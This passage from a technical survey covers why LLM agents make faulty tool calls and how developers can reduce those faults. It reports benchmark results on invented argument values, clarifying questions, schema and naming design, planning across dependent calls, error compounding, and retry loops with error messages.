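The counts add up to 360, but only about 227 records had any argument fault, so some records must be counted more than once. This is probably because a wrong name also sets the scores for value, type and format to zero, which produces ties. These ties inflate the count of wrong values a little, but wrong names and missing arguments together account for only 27 entries, too few to explain the gap between wrong values and other faults. A judge from another company, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, also found wrong values four to five times as often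 as the next most common fault.

Some of the faults would pass any schema check. Redis, a database for storing simple values, has a `set` command with an optional expiry time. When a scenario implied temporary storage, the generated call often had the right key and value but no expiry, so the data would have stayed in the database indefinitely. The tools for Git, which tracks versions of code, caused a different problem. They average 11.2 parameters each, and seven of them have a parameter called `ref`, whose meaning varies. It sets where a list of changes starts in one tool and what to compare against in another.

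A wrong argument can also do more damage than a wrong tool. *More Vulnerable than You Think (2025)* found that invented arguments usually reduced task success by more than 12%, compared with less than 8% for a wrong choice of tool. Agents often noticed that they had called the wrong tool and switched to another, but when an argument was wrong, they tended to trust the result and continue. For example, a refund agent that looks up the wrong customer's order gets back an ordinary order with no sign of a mistake.

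### Inventing a value instead of asking

*UniACE (2026)*, a framework for evaluating agents, accepts three responses to a missing required value: asking for it, inferring it correctly from context, or explaining why the task can't go ahead. Inventing the value or making the call without it counts as a failure. The refund agent can take the currency from the order, but if the customer writes only "I'd like some money back", it can't infer the amount.

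*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studied how often users leave such gaps. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 real online services. Among the requests with a problem, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained an error, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do and 11.3% were ambiguous. The researchers then added the same kinds of fault to clear requests to create a benchmark, NoisyToolBench.

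Each model was tested both with an ordinary prompt and with one that told it to check for missing details and ask before making a call. The table covers requests that lacked key information.

| Model | Asked the expected question: ordinary prompt | Asked the expected question: told to ask | Correct calls: ordinary prompt | Correct calls: told to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
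| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |

The instruction made every model ask more often and call more accurately, but still only 50% to 58% of the cases ended in correct calls. These figures may understate how well the models asked, because the simulated user answered only questions similar to one the researchers had written in advance. It gave a standard refusal to any other question, even a sensible one. With the instruction, most models asked only a modest number of unnecessary questions. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 0.62 per request.

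Wang and colleagues blame the invented values on next-token prediction, which trains a model to continue text plausibly. They didn't test this explanation, and their own results count against it as a full explanation. After a change of prompt, o3-mini went from never asking for the missing information to asking in 78% of cases, so it could notice the gap despite its training. It seems more likely that the models could recognise missing information but didn't treat asking as the expected response.

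Their later training and evaluation may have encouraged this. *When and What to Ask (2026)* points out that most benchmarks and training pipelines present a complete question and judge only the final answer, so a model gains nothing by asking. A survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations (2025)*, says that agents may wrongly assume they can complete a task with what they have, and then omit or fabricate a parameter. Neither paper reports an experiment that isolates the cause.

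Strict mode can make the problem worse, because once a model starts a call to `create_refund`, it has to fill in an amount, even if the customer never gave one. Unless the developer allows null, the model has to request a missing amount from the customer before starting the call.

### Clarifying questions in newer models

Newer models still have trouble deciding when to stop and ask. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a complete task and a nearly identical one with a single fault, such as a missing parameter, conflicting instructions or a failing tool. The agent had to refuse the faulty task or ask for clarification. It got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always asked would have scored zero.

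The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. These scores are averages over eight kinds of fault, so they don't show how well the models handled missing parameters alone. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at identifying when not to act. Some agents also detected the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat might cancel the flight before finding that it couldn't make the new booking.

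The latest evidence, from October 2026, concerns agents that operate websites through a browser instead of calling a tool for each task. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who phrased 74 tasks in their own words and sometimes left out requirements. The agent could ask up to five questions. The average share of requirements that the nine models met fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the simulated users.

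The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out.

Li, Cao and colleagues found that requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not recover the lost performance. Asking more questions would not have solved most of the problem, because in 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. Another 11.2% were not really failures, because the user had asked the agent to stop before the final step but the original test required it to finish.

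It makes sense for a shop to require its agent to ask about a value only where a wrong guess is costly, such as the amount of a refund. The prompt can tell the agent to ask whenever neither the customer nor the order supplies that value, and the shop's code can check the call before it runs.

### Descriptions, examples and fewer parameters

A developer can also improve the schema before any customer writes in. Part of the evidence for clear parameter descriptions is that models left out more arguments when Xiong and colleagues removed them. Rewriting existing descriptions has had less consistent effects. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) had four small models rewrite their own tool descriptions in one or two plain sentences, using the EasyTool method. They then tested the models on RoTBench, a benchmark of 105 requests and 568 tools.

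Qwen2.5-7B named the right tool and the right set of required parameters in 26.7% of requests, up from 20.0%, and Qwen2.5-3B did so in 12.4%, up from 7.6%. The share hardly changed for Llama-3.2-3B and fell from 17.1% to 14.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shorter text isn't necessarily better, and a small model may drop a detail that it later needs. The measure doesn't check parameter values, so it can't show whether clearer descriptions would prevent a refund of 400 euros.

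Example calls can show things that a type can't express, such as what an order number looks like or which optional fields belong together. Xiong and colleagues' experiment indirectly measures how much such examples help. When they removed the examples, task deviations were about 11 points more common than in the first row of their table for both ToolLLaMA and Qwen2.5-Plus, but the two GPT models showed no clear change.

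Xiong and colleagues also noticed that examples helped when the user's request lacked information, though this could also be a risk. An example can usefully show that a shop's order numbers start with "A-", but if the customer gives no amount and the model copies the one in the example, the call contains an invented value. Developers can reduce this risk by using obviously artificial values in examples for anything that has to come from the customer.

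The evidence for using fewer parameters is weaker. In Karumuri and colleagues' Agent Seer study of 222 tools, calls to tools with more parameters tended to score lower (correlation −0.29), as did calls to tools with a larger share of optional parameters (−0.30). Each factor explains less than a tenth of the variation in scores between tools. The study didn't test whether simplifying a tool improved its score, and tools with many parameters may simply do harder jobs.

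Removing a parameter eliminates errors in it if other software can supply the value. The shop already knows which currency the customer paid in, so its code can add the currency to the refund, and the model doesn't have to choose between EUR and USD. The code can also add the customer's identity if the customer has logged in. The shop can't remove `amount`, because only the customer knows how much they want back.

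### Renaming tools to suit the model

Models sometimes call a tool by a plausible name that isn't in the schema. Lee, Song and colleagues suspected that models fall back on names they saw often in training, so they developed PA-Tool, which renames tools and parameters to match.

PA-Tool gives the model a description of a tool and asks it for a name 32 times, with some randomness. For the refund tool, it might get several variants of `issue_refund` and a single `money_back`. It then scores each candidate $s_i$ by the number of other candidates that are spelled similarly:

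$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\left[d(s_i, s_j) \le 0.2\,\ell_{\max}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the length of the longest candidate. The name with the highest score replaces the original, and the software restores the original name when the model makes a call. Generating new names for a whole benchmark took 8 to 16 seconds, and the model needed no further training.

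The new names helped small models choose tools. On RoTBench, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool for 68.6% of requests, up from 58.1%. On another benchmark, its calls to nonexistent tools fell by 80%. The effect on parameters was much smaller. The share of requests with both the right tool and the right parameters rose by 1.0 to 2.9 percentage points for the four main models, or one to three requests out of 105.

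GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more on the same measure, rising from 34.3% to 44.8% and from 56.2% to 62.9%, but Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B did slightly worse. Better names evidently don't fix most failures in complete tasks. On the τ-bench shop tasks, which test the whole job including the argument values, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose only from 9.7% to 11.1%.

Constrained decoding also prevents invented tool names, so Lee, Song and colleagues tested it with and without the renaming. Each cell shows the share of RoTBench requests with the right tool, then the share with both the right tool and the right parameters.

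| Model | Original names | New names | Original names, constrained | New names, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% / 7.6% | 18.1% / 10.5% | 65.7% / 16.2% | 61.9% / 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% / 20.0% | 55.2% / 21.9% | 78.1% / 31.4% | 76.2% / 31.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% / 20.0% | 62.9% / 21.9% | 62.9% / 20.0% | 68.6% / 21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% / 17.1% | 68.6% / 18.1% | 64.8% / 16.2% | 63.8% / 20.0% |

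With the constraint on, the new names made three of the four models slightly worse at choosing tools. The two methods mostly solve the same problem, so a developer who already uses a strict mode has less reason to rename tools. The new names still helped three models with their parameters, most of all Qwen2.5-3B. However, the constraint in this test covered only tool names and allowed any object as the arguments. A strict mode that also enforces parameter names would probably leave less for PA-Tool to improve.

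Developers can get much of PA-Tool's benefit by choosing names that describe what each tool and parameter does. For Llama-3.1-8B, names that two software engineers wrote by hand worked nearly as well as PA-Tool's. Replacing the benchmark's names with meaningless strings, while leaving the descriptions intact, cut that model's share of correct tool choices from 58.1% to 31.9%. In a blind comparison, people preferred PA-Tool's names to the originals about five times as often as the reverse. Some of the originals were obscure, such as "Figlet" for a tool that turns text into decorative lettering.

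## Planning failures across dependent calls

A task can fail even if every call passes a schema check, because the calls depend on one another. To plan the refund, the agent has to recognize that `create_refund` needs the order number from `find_order`, call `find_order` first, pass the number to `create_refund`, and stop once the refund has been made.

The agent can get each of these wrong. If it runs `create_refund` first, it has no order number yet, so it must omit a required field or make up a number. The same thing happens if it writes both calls in a single turn, because it finishes the refund call before the shop has looked up the order. If the customer has two orders, the agent may copy the wrong number. If it stops after `find_order` and tells the customer that the money is on its way, the customer gets no refund. If it overlooks the first refund and sends another, the customer gets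 80 euros instead of 40. Of these errors, a schema check would catch only the missing field.

Researchers often describe these dependencies as a directed acyclic graph. Each call is a point in the graph, and an arrow runs from each call to any call that needs its result. The arrows never form a loop, so at least one order puts every call after the calls it depends on. The refund has only one such order. If the agent also had to look up the shop's returns policy, it could do so before or after `find_order`, since neither call needs the other's result.

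### How small error rates compound

Suppose a task takes $n$ calls, each call goes right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task with probability $p^n$:

| Success per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

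An agent that gets 95% of its calls right fails nearly two thirds of 20-call tasks. To complete 95% of those tasks, it would have to get about 99.7% of its calls right.

The agent does much better if it can repair its mistakes. If it makes a mistake with probability $e$ and repairs a share $r$ of them, it completes the task with probability

$$P = \left(1 - e(1-r)\right)^n$$

If an agent gets 5% of calls wrong but repairs four in five of those errors, 1% of calls remain wrong, and its success rate on 20-call tasks rises to 82%. This calculation assumes that a repair undoes the damage. An agent can easily look up an order again, but it may not be able to recover money it has sent to a stranger.

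Real mistakes are not independent. When some tasks are harder than others, assuming independence makes the predicted completion rate too low, as it does with pass^k. For example, an agent that gets every call right on half of its tasks and 90% of calls right on the other half averages 95% per call. It completes 56% of 20-call tasks, not the 36% predicted from that average.

One mistake can also lead to others. Once the agent has the wrong order number, it may read the wrong price and apply the wrong returns policy, and these results will all agree with one another. The later mistakes make no difference in the formula, because the first has already ruined the task, but in practice they make the first mistake harder to notice and so less likely to be corrected.

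The error rate may also rise as the conversation gets longer. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents whose success rates fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. The models could still read the information they needed but mostly lost track of the goal and repeated unproductive steps.

### Calls that run before their inputs exist

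*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of dependencies directly with FuncBenchGen, a program that invents new functions for every task. The program generates a random dependency graph and turns each node into a function with a meaningless name, such as `func_yep`. Each function returns a three-digit number that another function may need as an input. The model is given the function descriptions and some starting values and told which value to find, but it doesn't see the graph, so it has to work out the links by matching input and output types.

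A function returns the correct number only if the model passes exactly the right inputs. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number with no error message. The program creates the functions at the time of the test, so a model can't have seen the tasks in training.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025, varying the depth of the graph and the numbers of necessary and irrelevant functions. Each model could make at most twice the minimum number of calls. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

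| Model | 5 necessary calls | 10 necessary calls | 20 necessary calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results only partly fit the compounding formula. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of the five-call tasks, which corresponds to a success rate of about 94% per call. At that rate, it would have solved 53% of the ten-call tasks and 28% of the 20-call tasks, but it solved far fewer. Its decline between 10 and 20 calls, however, is almost exactly what a constant 91% per call would produce. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 6% of the 20-call tasks, more than the 2% the formula predicts from its ten-call score. Each figure averages over easy and hard graphs, and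 the easy ones probably keep the scores on long tasks from falling further.

The shape of the dependency graph can matter more than the number of calls. On tasks that required ten calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% when nine of the functions fed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% when the longest chain of dependencies had between four and eight links. It did slightly better than that when the functions formed a single chain, perhaps because there were fewer branches to keep track of.

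Irrelevant functions did the most harm when they could accept values from the necessary ones. A shop's agent would face the same difficulty if `find_order` and `find_invoice` both took an email address and returned a number. Functions with no link to the task did less harm, and GPT-5 did better with them than with no extra functions.

Maekawa and colleagues then classified the faulty calls by checking whether the function existed, whether the number of inputs was right, whether the model could already know the input values, and whether they were correct. The table gives the results for three of the models.

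| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function does not exist | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong number of inputs | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Value not yet known | 79.6% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| Incorrect value | 20.4% | 28.3% | 26.8% |

Across all seven models, between 67% and 81% of the errors were calls that used a value the model had not yet obtained. This is like calling `create_refund` before `find_order`. Checking function names and the number of inputs would have caught at most 2.6% of any model's errors.

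These are shares of faulty calls rather than failed tasks, so they give little weight to models that stop early. Gemini-2.5-Flash made only 235 faulty calls, compared with 6,054 for GPT-5, but it solved fewer tasks. In its failed attempts it made just over one call on average, even when the task needed 20, so its main problem was evidently stopping too early.

To help the models keep track, Maekawa and colleagues changed each function to return its result and a list of all values obtained so far. After `find_order`, for example, a shop's software could restate the customer's email address, the order number and the price. The list adds no new information, and it repeats any wrong values the model has obtained.

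This raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on five-call tasks with irrelevant functions that shared types with the necessary ones. Judging by the number of test settings, these figures probably represent 50 and 65 out of 80 tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Most other models also improved. A list of known values can't help much if a model stops after one call, and Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

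The tasks are also unusually hard because the function names mean nothing. As the PA-Tool experiments suggest, agents with well-named tools should do better.

### When the prompt gives the order

The prompt in *CostBench*, a travel-planning benchmark by Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), gives the model the basic order of the steps. The model identifies the traveller's preferences, searches for options, filters them and makes a final choice. Each tool needs the output of the previous step, and the benchmark rejects a call if that output isn't available yet. The table shows the number of failed calls on 381 five-step tasks.

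| Model | Inputs not ready | Wrong tool name or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 347 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 318 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 314 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43 | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0 | 0 |

In a typical error, a model called the second filtering tool straight after the search, without running the first filter. Qian and colleagues attribute such calls to models losing track of their progress. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since even Qwen3-8B made only six such calls.

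GPT-5 almost never made this error in CostBench but made thousands of similar ones in FuncBenchGen. It could evidently follow a sequence given in the prompt but had trouble inferring dependencies from function descriptions. A developer who knows that `find_order` must come first should therefore say so in the prompt or the tool description.

CostBench also tests whether the agent can find the cheapest plan. Some tools combine several consecutive steps at varying prices, so there are 15 ways to complete a five-step task and 127 to complete an eight-step one. GPT-5 found the cheapest plan in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro dropped from 83.7% to 35.2%. Most of these models still reached a correct answer in the large majority of cases, so the longer tasks mainly made their plans more expensive.

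Qian and colleagues then changed the conditions partway through. In one test, a tool stopped working and the agent received a message about it. In another, prices changed without an announcement, although the prompt had told the agent to check for changes at every step. The broken tool altered the best plan more, but the price change, which the agent had to notice for itself, hurt performance more. GPT-5 found the cheapest plan about 20 percentage points less often after a price change, and only 34.9% of the time in the hardest version of the test.

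### Drifting away from a workable path

Many agents also have to find their tools before they can plan with them. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent couldn't see the whole collection, so it had to search for tools by describing what it needed. Each task required at least five different tool calls, and the agent had up to 100 turns.

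Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. GPT-5.4-Mini solved only 3.1%, and more than half of its calls were invalid, so it often failed at making valid calls, a more basic skill than planning.

An agent can search forwards from the information it has or backwards from the information it needs. For the refund, it could search forwards for tools that accept an email address or backwards for tools that return an order number. Most models searched forwards more often, the weaker ones by a wide margin. Llama-3.1-8B made nearly 17 forward searches for every backward one. Models that searched backwards more often also solved more tasks (correlation 0.80 across the ten models), though this doesn't show that backward searching caused their success.

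Liu and colleagues also examined where failed attempts went wrong. They counted a call as progress if it produced a new value that at least one workable path required. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help and never progressed again. Across the four models in this analysis, the agent started making progress again after an unhelpful call in only 3.0% of failures.

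Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover once they drift. The 3.0% figure is weak evidence for this because it covers only failed attempts, so it excludes any agent that made a useless call, returned to a workable path and solved the task.

Before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed attempts, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward. It usually chose a tool from a recent search instead, while the useful one had often appeared more than two searches earlier. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because a useful tool reappeared after the drift in 42.5% of cases and the agent still often didn't choose it.

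The most severe tests blocked some of the tools the agent needed but always left at least one workable path. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.9% to about 30% when a single randomly chosen path remained, and to 11.4% when only the longest path remained.

Liu and colleagues replaced the blocked tools with ones that returned an error message, ones that did a related but different job, or ones that returned a plausible or obviously wrong value without an error, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. The silent failures did the most harm. Agents never passed an error message to another tool as input, but they reused the value from a silently broken tool in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%.

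The models also ended their failed attempts in different ways. GPT-5.4 reported that it couldn't find the answer in 77.3% of its failed attempts, although the prompt said that every task had a solution. Gemini-3.5-Flash usually kept searching until it ran out of turns. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value in 81.7% of its failed attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 58.8%. The benchmark scores all of these outcomes as zero, but a shop would much rather have an agent that gives up than one that confidently reports the wrong refund amount.

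Giving the agents more chances helped little. When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the software prompted it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. With tools blocked, most models improved by less than five percentage points. A real shop couldn't use this method as it stands, because its software would have no way to detect that the answer was wrong.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning commits too early

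In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents fail at long tasks because they choose each action by how good it looks at that moment. Suppose a shop closes an order after its first refund, and a customer wants both a partial refund and an exchange. Sending the refund immediately looks like progress, but it makes the exchange impossible, so the agent has to consider the exchange before it sends the refund.

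They describe this behaviour as a greedy policy. In state $s$, the agent gives each available action $a$ a score $\hat{u}(s,a)$ and takes the one with the highest score:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{u}(s,a)$$

If the score ever ranks one action above another, one can construct a task in which the preferred action leads to a dead end and the other leads to a large reward. The greedy agent then gets nothing, however large the reward. Beam search, which keeps several candidate plans, doesn't solve the problem, because enough attractive dead ends can push the good plan off the list. An agent that simulates one further step can avoid any dead end that is visible by then.

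The proof shows that greedy agents can fail badly, but not how often real tasks have this structure. Agents that look ahead can make the same mistake if they simulate three steps and the dead end appears on the fifth.

Wang, Wu and colleagues measured the effect on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. They gave the agents part of the database that was certain to contain a solution, and included traps, which were first steps that looked good but led to poor results. Their method, FLARE, simulates several sequences of actions, usually three steps deep, and has a language model compare them. It uses the results to choose the next action, then plans again from the new position.

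| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The differences in accuracy disappeared when the researchers forced every method to begin with a correct step, and every method failed when forced into a trap. This is good evidence that the first step decided the outcome on these tasks, though the tasks were designed to contain traps.

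In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents complete chores through a series of actions, FLARE raised the success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%, but a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. This result suggests that training can provide much of the same benefit, although Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that better reasoning alone can't produce reliable planning. A model can also consider later steps in its written reasoning, so step-by-step generation doesn't have to produce greedy decisions.

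Maekawa and colleagues reduced GPT-5's reasoning to the minimum on FuncBenchGen tasks that required five calls. The model solved more than half of the tasks when there were no irrelevant functions, but fewer than 20% in every other setting. GPT-5 therefore did much of its planning through reasoning.

Lookahead is also harder to use with real tools. An agent can explore a database of facts without changing it, but it can't issue a refund just to see the result. The shop would need a test copy of its system, or the model would have to predict the results, possibly wrongly. Simulating and comparing several sequences of calls uses many more tokens per decision.

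### Other explanations for failures on long tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues identify planning errors as one of several causes of failure on long tasks. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They made the tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. As tasks grew longer, the success rate held fairly steady at first, then dropped sharply at a point that depended on the type of task.

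A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. Planning errors, especially in dividing the task into parts, accounted for a substantial share, as did forgotten instructions and information lost from memory. One agent filtered a shop's products to show only new ones, but many steps later it put a refurbished item in the basket, even though the instruction was still in the text it could read. A database agent left deleted records in an early table, which made every later calculation that used the table wrong.

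Restating the instruction before the purchase might have prevented the basket error. Looking ahead wouldn't have, because the agent already had the instruction it needed. To prevent the database error, the agent needed to check the early table before using it in other calculations.

The failure categories are less certain than the success rates. Two human experts who labelled the same 40 failures reached a kappa of 0.61, and the language model's agreement with one human was higher, at 0.84. A failure can also belong to several categories, so a category's share doesn't show how many tasks an agent would complete if that cause were removed. Experiments that change one thing, such as restating known values or forcing the first step, are more informative. They suggest that memory and early commitment both matter, and that how much each matters depends on the task.

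More computation doesn't reliably solve either problem. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten agents in which neither longer reasoning nor several attempts at each task consistently improved results. The agents often couldn't tell which of their attempts had succeeded.

Models have planned more reliably when external programs check their work. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips that must meet many requirements at once, GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan in 0.6% of cases. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best combination of a reasoning model with external programs that checked and criticised its plans reached about 65%. Travel plans are easier to check than many tool-using tasks, because a program can compare a plan with a list of requirements before anyone books anything.

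### Scores of newer models

All of these planning experiments tested models older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so their success rates don't show the limits of current models. Errors can disappear from one generation to the next, as calls with missing inputs did between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in CostBench.

Some multi-step benchmarks were already too easy before the current models appeared. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the steps of maths solutions into tools that a model has to combine. Accuracy fell as the number of dependent steps rose. GPT-4o-mini solved 57.9% of the problems, while GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro all scored between 98% and 99%.

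Those high scores are weak evidence of planning ability, because GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro mostly solved the maths themselves, using a tool on only 3.9% and 5.4% of the problems respectively. Claude 4.6 used tools on 65.6% of the problems and got 97.9% of those right, which is more informative. But it did almost as well when Choi and colleagues removed the intended tools, so it may not have needed them either.

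For the latest generation, the nearest available scores come from agents that write code or operate a computer.

| Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding Agent Index | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding Agent Index | 70 |

The computer-use scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the coding scores from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks of that length require an agent to keep track of many dependent actions, so these models can sustain plans much longer than those needed for the five-call tasks that GPT-5 often failed in FuncBenchGen. But clicking through a program or editing code gives the agent different feedback than calling a business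 tool does, and neither score measures how often it would call `create_refund` too early.

GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The older failure rates are therefore even less useful for predicting how often current models will fail, but a developer can reuse the experiments behind them. The developer can block a tool, return a wrong value without an error or add a similar tool, then check whether a current model still completes the shop's own tasks.

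## Validation, error messages and retries

When a validator rejects a call, the model can usually read the error and try again. Retrying can fix errors that software detects, but not a mistaken refund of 400 euros that passes every check. It can also refund a customer twice if the first refund went through but the reply got lost.

### The repair loop

For the refund agent, the loop has four steps:

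1. The validator checks the call before any money moves.
2. If the call fails, the software returns an error that identifies the problem, such as a missing `currency`.
3. The model writes a new call, taking the missing value from the conversation or an earlier result.
4. The software checks the new call, and ends the loop after a set number of failed attempts.

*Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026, Agentic AI Foundation) adds two rules. The software should refuse a call with exactly the same arguments as one that just failed. It should also separate validation errors, which the model can repair, from business decisions such as a refused refund, which the model should accept.

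Several agent frameworks include a loop of this kind. Google's Agent Development Kit, for example, has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance each time. *Same Error, Different Recovery* surveyed these features in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them.

Caldeira demonstrates the retry loop with a bank's `transfer_funds` tool, which requires a compliance code for transfers above 10,000 dollars. One version of the tool states this rule only in its descriptions, and the other enforces it in the schema. Caldeira sent each version a transfer of 12,500 dollars without the code. The first returned "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The second returned an error stating that `compliance_approval_code` is a required property, and the agent copied the code from its prompt and completed the transfer on the next attempt. Neither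 version recorded an illegal transfer.

This is a useful template for a repair loop, but it doesn't show that the better message caused the repair. Caldeira removed the code from the first call because a capable model would often have included it. The software also started the repair loop only after a validation error, so the model never got a chance to respond to "transfer rejected".

### When the wording of an error matters

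*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tests how the wording of an error message affects five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Xu and Wu replayed tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and returned one of six messages. An agent counted as recovered if it still brought the system into the required state. The table gives the average recovery rate for four of the messages. The last two messages in the table state the cause and add a next step, either a call to one of the agent's own tools or something the agent can't do, such as running a terminal command.

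| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a tool to call | Cause and an impossible step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Resource does not exist | 98% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
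| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% | 8% |

In the first four rows, the agent's own call is wrong, and the wording of the error message made almost no difference. The model can find the missing field by comparing its call with the schema. So a recent frontier model probably doesn't need the detailed message in Caldeira's example, as long as the software lets it try again. Other models may need more help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* cites an experiment in which feedback that listed the permitted alternatives raised one model's repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50 tasks.

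In the last three rows, the agent can't see the problem in its call, so it has to rely on the error message. In Xu and Wu's tests of an expired login, the message sometimes included an instruction to run a terminal command, copied from a real server. The agents had no terminal, but they did have a login tool. They usually used it when the message gave only the cause, but when the command was added, more than half of the attempts ended without a repair. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, while the older GPT-5.5's fell only from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu suggest that the newest models take written instructions more literally. This fits OpenAI's guidance on Astra, though Xu and Wu tested only one company's models.

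With rate-limit errors, agents recovered in 59% of cases when the message was only "Operation failed.", because many of them tried again. They recovered in 5% of cases when given an accurate statement of the cause, and in 6% when given GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying." Naming the call to repeat raised the recovery rate to 88%. However, the test favours quick retries, since the repeated call always succeeded at once, and a real service might have rejected it again. A low recovery rate can also be the right outcome, because many companies would want an agent that lacks a permission to stop rather than log in again and retry.

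Error messages often give unhelpful advice. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of the 67 messages about credentials that suggested a next step, 62 asked for a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. A server's developer can instead name one of the server's own tools in the message. An agent's developer can't rewrite other people's servers, but can have a small model delete the advice before the agent reads it. This raised recovery from expired logins to 82%. Deleting advice would do harm where the agent needs it, as with a missing permission.

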